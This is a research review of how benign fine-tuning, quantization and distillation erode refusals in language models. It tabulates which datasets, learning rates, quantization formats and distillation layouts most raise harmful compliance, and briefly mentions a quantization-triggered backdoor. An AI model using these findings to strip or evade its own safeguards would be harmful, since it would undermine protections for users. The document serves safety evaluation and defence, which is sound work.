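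With full training, adding data made little difference, presumably because the first 100 examples had already removed most of the refusals. Extra passes through the same data don't reliably weaken refusals further either. Qi and colleagues found that harmful compliance didn't rise steadily with more passes, and suggested that an overtrained model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. Kim and colleagues found that the number of passes mattered little at a high learning rate, because harmful compliance jumped early and stayed high.

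### Which data do the damage?

If a few examples cause most of the loss of refusals, a team could protect its model by removing them. As the previous section noted, removing the examples whose gradients conflict most with refusal is not enough. The detailed figures come from three versions of Llama 3.1 that Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples each, chosen either at random or by one of two methods that select for low conflict.

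| Version of Llama 3.1 | Random 100 | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Carefully selecting examples lowered harmful compliance by up to 29 points, but in one case the selected examples did more damage than random ones. All these runs used the harsh settings described above. Selection might achieve more with gentler training, where there is less damage to offset.

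*DataShield* (2026), which proposes a way to filter training data, reports that fine-tuning on random samples from Alpaca and from Dolly also weakened safeguards in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. So a model can lose refusals without an unusual dataset or an unlucky sample.

Whole datasets can differ far more than these subsets. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction dataset, and found no unsafe replies. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.19%. The rates were 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. The ORCA models also scored better on MT-Bench than the Dolly model, so a failure to learn from the fine-tuning data does not explain why they kept their refusals.

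One proposed explanation is that the new data resembles the data that originally taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that the closer the resemblance, the more the model's refusals weaken. Companies rarely publish their refusal data, so the researchers built their own chat models from the Llama-2 base model. For each later task, they chose the refusal examples most similar to it, the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity by the angle between the model's internal representations of two examples.

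Models trained on dissimilar refusal data did keep their safeguards slightly better. With 5,000 refusal examples, harmful compliance after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.7% for the most similar set and 39.7% for the least similar. After fine-tuning on the Samsum dialogue summaries, it was 39.0% and 35.7%. With 1,000 refusal examples, the gaps were three points on Alpaca and about seven on Samsum. But the random set of 1,000 had the highest harmful compliance on Alpaca, at 56.3%, which doesn't fit the theory.

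The amount of refusal data mattered more. Models trained on the full set of about 7,700 refusal examples ended at 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after fine-tuning on Samsum, well below the models trained on smaller sets. All of these models may be more fragile than commercial ones, since they had far less safety training.

Kim and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. Of their three datasets, ORCA was the most similar to a public collection of safety data, yet fine-tuning on it harmed safety the least. However, they used a different similarity measure and safety dataset from Hsiung and colleagues, and even ORCA scored only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Kim and colleagues doubted that similarity could explain much, and the gaps that Hsiung and colleagues measured are too small to give much reason to disagree.

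### Language

A company adapting a model for Brazil or India will often fine-tune it in Portuguese or Hindi but test its safety in English, because most safety tests are in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, examined what such a test could miss. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight other languages and trained LoRA adapters for six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They then sent each fine-tuned model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in its fine-tuning language.

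The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model originally complied with 30.2% of the harmful requests in English. That rose to 65.5% after training in English, 72.0% after Portuguese and 76.8% after Hindi. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, English training barely changed compliance with English requests, and training in other languages generally reduced it. But after Portuguese training, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, an increase that testing only in English would have missed.

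Some of that fourfold rise may reflect better Portuguese. Before fine-tuning, models usually complied with harmful requests less often in other languages than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that training may have improved their command of those languages. A model that could barely write a useful answer in Portuguese would have had a low harmful-compliance rate for reasons unrelated to refusal. After fine-tuning, its users would still get more harmful answers than before.

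In other models, compliance fell. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance in English dropped from 83.2% to 36.5% after Hindi training. It also answered fewer harmless requests, so the model had probably deteriorated overall. Compliance showed no consistent relationship with scores on a shortened MMLU. They tended to rise together in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, but in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, compliance rose as the MMLU score fell.

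The adapters in these runs had a strong effect on the weights, with α/r set to 8. When the researchers lowered α/r to 2, English training raised the smaller Gemma's harmful compliance to 44.1% instead of 65.5%. The change made little difference for the Hindi version tested in Hindi, where harmful compliance rose from 16.6% to 43.3%, compared with 42.0% when α/r was 8.

Public instruction datasets treated as harmless can contain a few questionable examples. An automated check of 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca flagged 0.6% of them, or about six. But in this study, Hawkins and colleagues read through their English examples to make sure that none touched on a harmful subject, and many of their models still lost refusals.

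### Training a model to refuse less

Teams sometimes fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. They collect harmless requests that it declined, write the answers it should have given and train it on those. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training can also make the model answer harmful requests, even though the training data contain none.

One explanation is that the model may learn a general habit of answering requests it would once have refused. If it can instead learn a narrow exception for only the training requests, it keeps most of its other refusals.

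Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1% of 520 harmful requests without a refusal phrase before fine-tuning, and 94% after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples of this kind. An automated check had flagged none of the examples as harmful. Refusals of ordinary instructions barely changed, rising from 3.0% to 3.5%, so everyday use would not have revealed the change.

The 94% figure overstates how dangerous the answers were. Their average harm rating was 2.8 out of 5, so many replies contained no refusal but gave limited harmful help. The researchers had also designed the data to produce a strong effect. When they fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on two other datasets built on the same idea, harmful compliance was 5% and 23%, compared with 4% for ordinary Alpaca data.

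Wang and colleagues tried to confirm their explanation by training the model to refuse the same requests. Harmful compliance fell to zero, as they had predicted. But the resulting models also refused between two thirds and all of the ordinary instructions, so they would have refused harmful requests whether or not the explanation was right. The researchers report this control as unresolved.

A project to reduce over-refusal trains a model in the same way as these experiments. None of the experiments was an attempt to fix over-refusal in a real product, so the size of the risk there is unknown, but two of the usual precautions would not help much. Screening the data for harmful content would remove nothing, and mixing in ordinary examples wouldn't reliably work. When the researchers added up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, harmful compliance stayed above 50% in every mixture.

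### Experiments that found little loss

The broadest comparison of adapter methods found no consistent effect on safety. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of harmless conversations. They used LoRA, IA³, prompt-tuning and P-tuning, which all leave the original weights frozen. IA³ uses trained values to strengthen or weaken certain signals inside the model, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning place trained vectors in front of the user's text.

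Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe replies fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Some models became safer and others became less safe. LoRA and IA³ tended to improve safety slightly, whereas the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it and gave more erratic results. Among the base models, only Gemma showed a significant average decline. Mistral varied most. Its developer had not described any safety training, and it gave safe replies to only 55% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so that share had room to rise or fall.

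This is fairly reassuring for most people who train adapters, because nearly all of them use LoRA. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of about 50,000 adapters from Hugging Face, and 48,007 were LoRA. But the average leaves out some of the most heavily damaged models. The team trained 264 models, then dropped 10 that failed to run and 19 whose conversation had deteriorated badly. Dropping them makes sense when looking for hidden danger, since nobody would release a model that can't hold a conversation. But the failures came mostly from high learning rates or particular pairings of method and dataset, so the average probably understates how much damage rough training can do.

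Wang and colleagues also found little damage from ordinary data. After adapter training on 1,000 Alpaca examples, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 4% of harmful requests. It answered 2% after training on Samsum summaries and 3% after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These rates are much lower than the 44.8% that Guo and colleagues reported for an adapter trained on the same kind of data.

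Much of the gap could come from the amount of training. The table counts an example again each time the model passes over it.

| Adapter experiment | Learning rate | Examples processed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 | 2.4% harmful compliance |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 | 4% harmful compliance |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 25,000 | 44.8% harmful compliance |
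| Taraghi and colleagues, four models | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 1 × 10⁻³ | 21,000 to 104,000 | Safe replies down 2.6 points on average |

The first three rows are compatible because Llama mostly keeps its refusals after a little adapter training but not after a lot. However, the studies also tested refusals differently. Wang and colleagues used a different list of harmful requests and looked for refusal phrases, while Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each reply.

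Even the shortest runs by Taraghi and colleagues processed nearly as many examples as the most damaging run, and the longest processed about four times as many, so the amount of training alone can't explain their result. Most of their runs used a tenth of the learning rate, and their LoRA adapters had rank 4 instead of 32, so they trained an eighth as many numbers. Both differences should limit the damage, but they also tried a learning rate five times higher than the one Guo and colleagues used, and the higher rate made little difference among the models they kept. Their training data, conversations with chat assistants, may be part of the explanation, since the ORCA result shows that some instruction datasets do almost no harm where Alpaca does a lot.

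Results differ even on the same data. Asif and Amiri report that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Wang and colleagues found that GSM8K had almost no effect on their smaller Llama. The model, the amount of training, or both could explain the difference. To settle the question, researchers would need to train one model on one dataset and test it on one list of harmful requests, varying the learning rate and the number of updates separately.

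## Does quantization weaken refusals?

Quantization to 8 bits per weight rarely weakens refusals, but results at 4 bits are mixed. Some 4-bit models refuse about as often as the original models. In one audit, others lost more than half of their refusals while their quality scores rose.

### How quantization rounds a weight

Post-training quantization starts with a finished model and moves its weights to the nearest values on a coarse grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give the rule as

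Q(w) = s × round((w − z) / s) + z

where s is the gap between neighbouring grid values and z fixes the grid's position. Four bits can represent 16 different values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values over that range are 0.05 apart, so s = 0.05 and z = −0.30. A weight of 0.12 then becomes

0.05 × round(0.42 / 0.05) − 0.30 = 0.05 × 8 − 0.30 = 0.10

The error is 0.02. With 8 bits, the grid has 256 values, and the same weight rounds to about 0.1206. With 2 bits, the grid has only four values, and the weight rounds to 0.20.

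Three families of formats dominate local use: GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and its version names give the approximate number of bits per weight, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K. The K versions divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, and some keep the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. GPTQ rounds weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales the weights that act on the largest signals before rounding, so that they lose less precision. GPTQ and AWQ both require running a small amount of sample text, called calibration data, through the model, while basic GGUF rounding does not.

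### What the procedure tries to preserve

Methods of this kind generally aim for a small reconstruction error. If a layer has weights W and receives inputs X, the error from rounding its weights is

E = ‖WX − Q(W)X‖²

or the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the original layer and those of the rounded one. Wee and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective refers to refusals. With zero error on every possible input, the model would behave exactly as before and keep all its refusals. But rounding always leaves some error, and the formula treats an error that turns a refusal into an answer the same as an equally large error that nobody would notice.

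The inputs X also come from the calibration data, which is usually ordinary text. For example, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) calibrated GPTQ on 128 samples from Wikipedia. If the samples contain no harmful requests, the procedure never measures how much rounding changes the model's response to one.

Wee and colleagues' experiments only partly support their argument. With the best existing method they tested, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a safety exam fell from 62.6% to 57.5%, while its average across 11 general tests fell less, from 68.0% to 65.3%. The team also rounded the model's activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. The exam was multiple choice, so a model could do worse on it and still refuse harmful requests.

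### An audit of 51 versions

Kadadekar tested whether a good quality score can justify skipping safety tests on a quantized model. The audit covered 51 versions of six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Microsoft's Phi-2, and Mistral 7B. Forty versions were a GGUF series ranging from 16 bits down to about 2. Five used AWQ and six used GPTQ, all at 4 bits. Six of the 51 versions served as baselines for the other 45.

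Each version answered 735 prompts that tested quality, including summaries, code and exam questions. It also answered 468 that tested safety, covering harmful requests, attempts to get round refusals, common misconceptions and social bias. The most important quality score here is BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B judged the safety replies. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged 11,470 of them again, and all ten cases in the table below still held under its verdicts.

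| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
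| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

All changes are in percentage points. The first nine versions are hidden-danger cases. The tenth narrowly misses the definition because its BERTScore fell by more than two points.

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ would refuse about 682 fewer out of 1,000 harmful requests like those in the test than the original model. Its BERTScore rose by 8.49 points, so a team that checked only that metric would approve it.

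The cases near the bottom of the table are less certain. Every change in refusals is a whole multiple of 1/220, which suggests that each version was tested on about 220 relevant prompts. A fall of 12.27 points is then a net loss of 27 refusals, with a margin of error of at least four points either way. On a new set of prompts, Mistral under GPTQ and Qwen under Q2_K could both fall short of the ten-point threshold. The three largest losses are far too big for this margin of error to bring them below it.

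Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden-danger cases. The two made from Qwen2.5 1.5B got worse in both quality and safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The remaining two, made from Qwen2.5 7B, apparently passed.

| Format | Versions | Hidden-danger cases | Rejected | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
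| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

Refusals changed by at most 2.73 points in the 16 versions from Q8_0 to Q5_K_M, though Kadadekar still recommends testing them. The AI judge generally found smaller changes than the refusal measure in the first table. It found no change as large as ten points in any Q3_K_S version, so the Llama 3.2 1B result in that format depends on which measure is used.

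Oddly, AWQ and GPTQ did much worse than Q2_K. Their 4-bit grids have 16 values, compared with four in a 2-bit grid, so if rounding error alone destroyed refusals, Q2_K should have lost the most. The rise of more than eight points in Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore is also odd, since a model can't learn anything from rounding.

Some of the reported loss could come from differences in software, unless each 4-bit version and its 16-bit baseline ran in the same program. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in Ollama and used different tools for AWQ and GPTQ, and the paper combines earlier GGUF results with newer runs. Requests to a chat model should follow a particular layout, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. If one program adds those markers and another leaves them out, a model may refuse less and write differently even if its weights are identical. Users would still get the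 harmful answers, but because of the prompt layout rather than the quantization format, so the remedy would be to fix the layout.

### Looking inside the quantized models

Kadadekar then looked for an internal sign that would separate the dangerous versions from the others. This part of the study covered the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions and the 16-bit originals.

Quantization barely changed the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Kadadekar compared the direction in each quantized model with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every version, so no direction turned by more than about 14 degrees. The small differences between versions had no detectable link to refusal behaviour.

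Kadadekar also measured quantization error in safety-associated neurons, defined as the 5% in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the rest, which is direct evidence that rounding disturbs the parts of a model that respond to harmful requests. But the imbalance was about the same in the versions that failed and those that didn't, so it couldn't predict a failure. The model's uncertainty about its first token and the reliability of its confidence couldn't predict one either.

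These results are compatible with the narrow margins described earlier, because cosine similarity ignores length and so wouldn't detect a slightly weaker refusal signal. Kadadekar lists the signal's strength as something to measure next. The results are also compatible with the software causing part of the loss, since a badly formatted prompt leaves the weights intact. With only 11 quantized versions, the probes could have missed any relationship that wasn't strong.

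In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) found that quantization changed models internally without any loss of refusals. They read out the words that each layer's activity pointed to just before the model began its reply. After quantization to NF4, a 4-bit format, the three ordinary Qwen3 models showed relatively more words associated with compliance on dangerous prompts. None of the six models tested gave more harmful answers under NF4. The three models may have moved closer to complying, but the method relies on a fixed word list and can't show that these words influence the reply.

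### Studies that found smaller changes

Most other measurements show much smaller effects than the worst cases in Kadadekar's audit. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested three quantized versions of Qwen3 4B on 300 harmful requests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested five quantization methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models of similar size on 450 harmful medical requests. The table gives a selection of 4-bit results from these three studies, along with those of Prosvirnin and colleagues.

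| Study | Model | 4-bit method | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Simple rounding | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | AWQ | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Gemma 7B | GPTQ | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 9.7% | 11.0% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ | 12.7% | 15.0% |
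| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | NF4 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | NF4 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | NF4 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | Qwen2.5 7B | GPTQ | 62.7% | 69.3% |

Many of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. For example, the rise in Qwen3 4B from 14.7% to 19.0% is 13 extra harmful answers out of 300. When Agnihotri and colleagues sent the same model 426 requests and used a different judge, harmful compliance rose from 35.9% to 44.1%, which is better evidence of a real loss. Simple rounding also lowered this model's MMLU score by 4.4 points. AWQ made the model slightly safer on the 300 harmful requests, but the model then complied with somewhat more requests to deceive people (45.3% compared with 42.7%).

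The measured effect of quantization can depend heavily on which requests are tested. GPTQ raised Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance by 2.3 points in the general test but by 6.6 points in the medical one, while the model's scores on two medical exams fell by less than a point. The original model refused only 37.3% of the medical requests, so it may have been close to complying with many of those it did refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refused more medical requests after quantization.

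Some apparent losses of safety are losses of coherence. After simple 4-bit rounding, Qwen3 1.7B's apparent rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But Agnihotri and colleagues found that 42% of its replies were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3%, and its score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Al Hakim and colleagues reported an even clearer case, in which one 8-bit method left Gemma 7B producing only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two automatic graders scored all its replies as harmful. Quality checks would catch both models, so they are poor examples of hidden danger.

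The losses were often larger outside English. Under GPTQ, Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe replies was almost unchanged in English but dropped from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell by 4.6 points in English and 16.5 in Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues counted nonsensical replies separately from safe ones, so part of each drop may come from nonsensical replies rather than harmful ones. The quantized Llama model was also damaged in other ways, since its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety exam fell from 76.5% to 34.7%.

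Earlier work was also fairly reassuring. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that quantization was generally safer than pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights. Quantizing Llama 2 models to 4 bits or more preserved their fairness or even improved it. But that result concerns social bias, so we can infer little from it about refusals.

A refusal rate can also stay nearly the same while the model changes which requests it refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a related technique that compresses the model's working memory of the conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B refused 61.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 63.1% before compression. But it answered about 15% of the requests it had originally refused, and it refused nearly as many that it had originally answered. At 2 bits,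 its refusal rate fell to 17.7%.

### What could explain the differences?

The number of bits matters, but formats with the same number can behave very differently. GGUF's Q4_K_M stores some parts of the model with more than 4 bits and uses a separate scale for each small block of weights. GPTQ and AWQ commonly share one scale among 128 weights. A single unusually large weight in such a group widens the range the scale must cover, which makes the rounding coarser for all the others. This could help explain why Q4_K_M did better than AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's audit, but it can't explain why those two did worse than Q2_K.

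Some quantization methods also train the model, which makes the effect of rounding hard to isolate. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with AWQ, which involves no training. Before quantization, the model answered 0.3% of harmful requests.

| Method | Trains the model? | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | No | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
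| AQLM | Yes | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| LLM-QAT | Yes | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| QLoRA | Yes | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |

The three training methods used ordinary conversations, and going from 8 bits to 4 made almost no difference to their results. Since 8-bit rounding changes each weight so little, most of the damage at those levels probably came from fine-tuning. QLoRA, a popular method, trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, so many of its users are making two of the five changes at once. AWQ's rise to 10.5% at 8 bits is harder to explain, because the other studies found little or no change at that precision.

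Chen and colleagues also report that a model quantized to 4 bits with AWQ complied with 42.4% of harmful requests, but in that test they altered how the model picked its words to make unsafe answers more likely. The unquantized model complied with 25.1% under the same conditions, so quantization added about 17 percentage points.

Calibration data is another possible cause. It can have a large effect when the method includes training. With AQLM at 4 bits, harmful compliance was 18.5% when the data consisted of ordinary conversations and above 75% when it included examples chosen to encourage harmful compliance. GPTQ and AWQ use their samples only to decide how to round, so the choice of samples should have less effect. If the samples are mostly English, these methods will preserve the model's behaviour better in English than in other languages, which fits the larger losses in Korean and Arabic.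 None of these studies tested this by varying the language of the samples.

Rounding may also erase small changes that refusal training made. In the earlier example, suppose refusal training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.12. Four-bit rounding puts it back to 0.10. If refusal training moved another weight from 0.11 to 0.13, rounding would take it to 0.15 and exaggerate the change. These errors partly cancel out over many weights, so refusals can survive, but the result is noisier when the trained changes are smaller. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that refusals newly trained into Qwen2.5 1.5B dropped sharply under some low-bit formats. An attacker can also deliberately release a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it.

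Model size might also matter. Kadadekar's largest losses were in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, while Mistral 7B lost between 11 and 16 points. But the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested lost nothing under NF4, so not every small model is affected. Kadadekar tested no models above the 7-billion class and warns against applying the results to larger systems.

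Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides the best evidence about a much larger model. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The company tested it at 16 bits and in two compressed versions.

| Version of Beam | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered | Average change on 22 capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
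| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% | n/a |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% | +0.03 points |
| 4-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% | −0.45 points |

Refusals held even though the calibration data for the 4-bit version consisted mostly of software-engineering sessions, so an objective with no term for refusals doesn't necessarily destroy them. The reason may be the quantization method rather than size. Reflection AI gave every 16 weights their own scale and quantized only the expert sub-networks, a pool of components from which the model selects a few for each token, leaving the other parts at higher precision. These results cover the company's own compressed versions, so anyone who downloads the 16-bit model and quantizes it by another method would have to test the refusals again.

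## Do distilled models inherit their teachers' refusals?

Unlike a quantized model, which keeps a rounded copy of every original weight, a distilled student gets only examples of its teacher's output. It can learn the teacher's refusals only if those examples include them, and often they don't. For instance, a company that wants a small medical model will collect a larger model's answers to medical questions, and few of those answers will be refusals.

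Whether a distilled student refuses depends partly on the model it was built on. A student built on a base model with no refusal training may never learn to refuse. A student built on a chat model already refuses, but distillation may weaken that behavior, just as benign fine-tuning can. Testers have to compare the student with its teacher to find refusals it never learned, and with the chat model it was built on to find refusals it lost.

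### What the student learns from

The simplest distillation method uses only text. A team sends prompts to the teacher, saves the replies and fine-tunes the student on them in the ordinary way.

A team that can also see the teacher's probabilities for each token can use those too. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used the loss

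L = (1 − α) × [−log q(y | x)] + α × Σ p log(p / q)

where x is the prompt, y is a reference answer, and p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. The first part rewards the student for reproducing the reference answer, and the second for matching the teacher. With α = 0.5, the two count equally.

Suppose a teacher opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and the student does so 60% of the time. If complying is the only alternative, the second part of the loss is

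0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.60) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.40) ≈ 0.42

When the dataset includes harmful prompts that the teacher refuses, the student learns to refuse more as training reduces the distillation loss. But the loss covers only the prompts in the dataset, so if none of them is harmful, nothing rewards the student for refusing as its teacher does.

Some versions divide both models' logits by a temperature before computing the probabilities, which gives more weight to the teacher's less likely choices. However, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) found that higher temperatures made students resemble their teachers less.

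### Training only on harmless answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 answers that Meditron-7B, a medical model, gave to harmless questions. They then tested Meditron-7B, and Llama before and after this training, on 50 harmful medical requests they wrote themselves and 5,000 that a language model generated.

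| Model | Failed to refuse, 50 requests | Unsafe replies, 50 requests | Unsafe replies, 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 before distillation | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 after distillation | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

Llama already failed to refuse 39 of the 50 requests, so it had few refusals to lose. Its refusal results therefore mostly reflect training it never received. The rise in unsafe replies is larger and may come partly from the medical training, which could have made the model more likely to give specific advice. In the larger test, replies with hazardous specialised advice rose from 930 to 1,685.

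The study is weaker evidence about the teacher. Meditron refused 86% of the 50 requests, yet a moderation model rated 66% of its replies unsafe, so at least half of its replies counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either the two measures are unreliable or Meditron often declined and then helped anyway. The 5,000 generated requests were rewordings of a much smaller set, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 independent requests would.

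Jahan and Sun describe the student as a close functional copy of Meditron, but its answers to harmless questions scored slightly lower for similarity in meaning to Meditron's than the original Llama's did (0.42 against 0.50). In the experiment, harmless answers alone didn't teach the student to refuse, but the results don't show that it gained Meditron's medical skill.

### Students that already refused

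Budathoki and colleagues began with chat models that already refused harmful requests. They paired each student with a larger teacher from the same family: Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Qwen2.5 3B with Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for each student, making eight passes through about 11,400 examples from Dolly.

They did this once with the usual chat layout and its turn markers, and once with plain text. They then tested all the students on four collections of harmful requests in the chat layout. They measured utility with ROUGE-L, which scores how closely the wording of a reply follows a reference answer.

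| Student | Training layout | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Not distilled | 2.98% | 7.25% | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| Llama 3B | Plain text | 3.07% | 6.00% | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| Llama 3B | Chat | 4.99% | 8.75% | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Gemma 2B | Not distilled | 0% | 1.50% | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| Gemma 2B | Plain text | 0% | 1.50% | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
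| Gemma 2B | Chat | 4.00% | 6.50% | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
| Qwen 3B | Not distilled | 0% | 2.75% | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| Qwen 3B | Plain text | 1.06% | 3.25% | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
| Qwen 3B | Chat | 5.87% | 11.00% | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

With the chat layout, harmful compliance rose on every test for every student. The largest increases were 27.57 points for Llama on HarmBench and 35.32 for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Average utility rose by six to nine points.

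The utility gain probably overstates what the students learned. One of the four utility tests consists of Dolly questions, and a student can score higher just by copying the style of Dolly's answers. On another test, Vicuna, all three chat-trained students lost one to two points.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's layout. They tested this by giving the teacher and the student different layouts. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

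| Who used the chat layout | Llama on HarmBench | Gemma on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +17.63 | +3.14 |
| Teacher only | −0.74 | +0.86 |
| Student only | +1.26 | +2.29 |
| Both | +27.57 | +35.32 |

These results don't support the claim that the student's layout drove the damage. If it had, using chat for the student alone should have done much of the harm, but it did less than using plain text for both teacher and student. The chat layout led to large rises only when both used it.

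The teacher clearly affects the result for Gemma. Gemma's harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench was 53.18% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same chat-formatted data without a teacher, but only 18.33% with a plain-text teacher. The teacher's probabilities may have held the student close to its original behaviour, or the format mismatch may have kept it from learning much. Utility scores for the mismatched pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any.

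Alternatively, the teachers may have lost refusals themselves. The paper's detailed utility results describe them as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning in the chat layout raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%. A student that matched such a teacher could have inherited this higher compliance.

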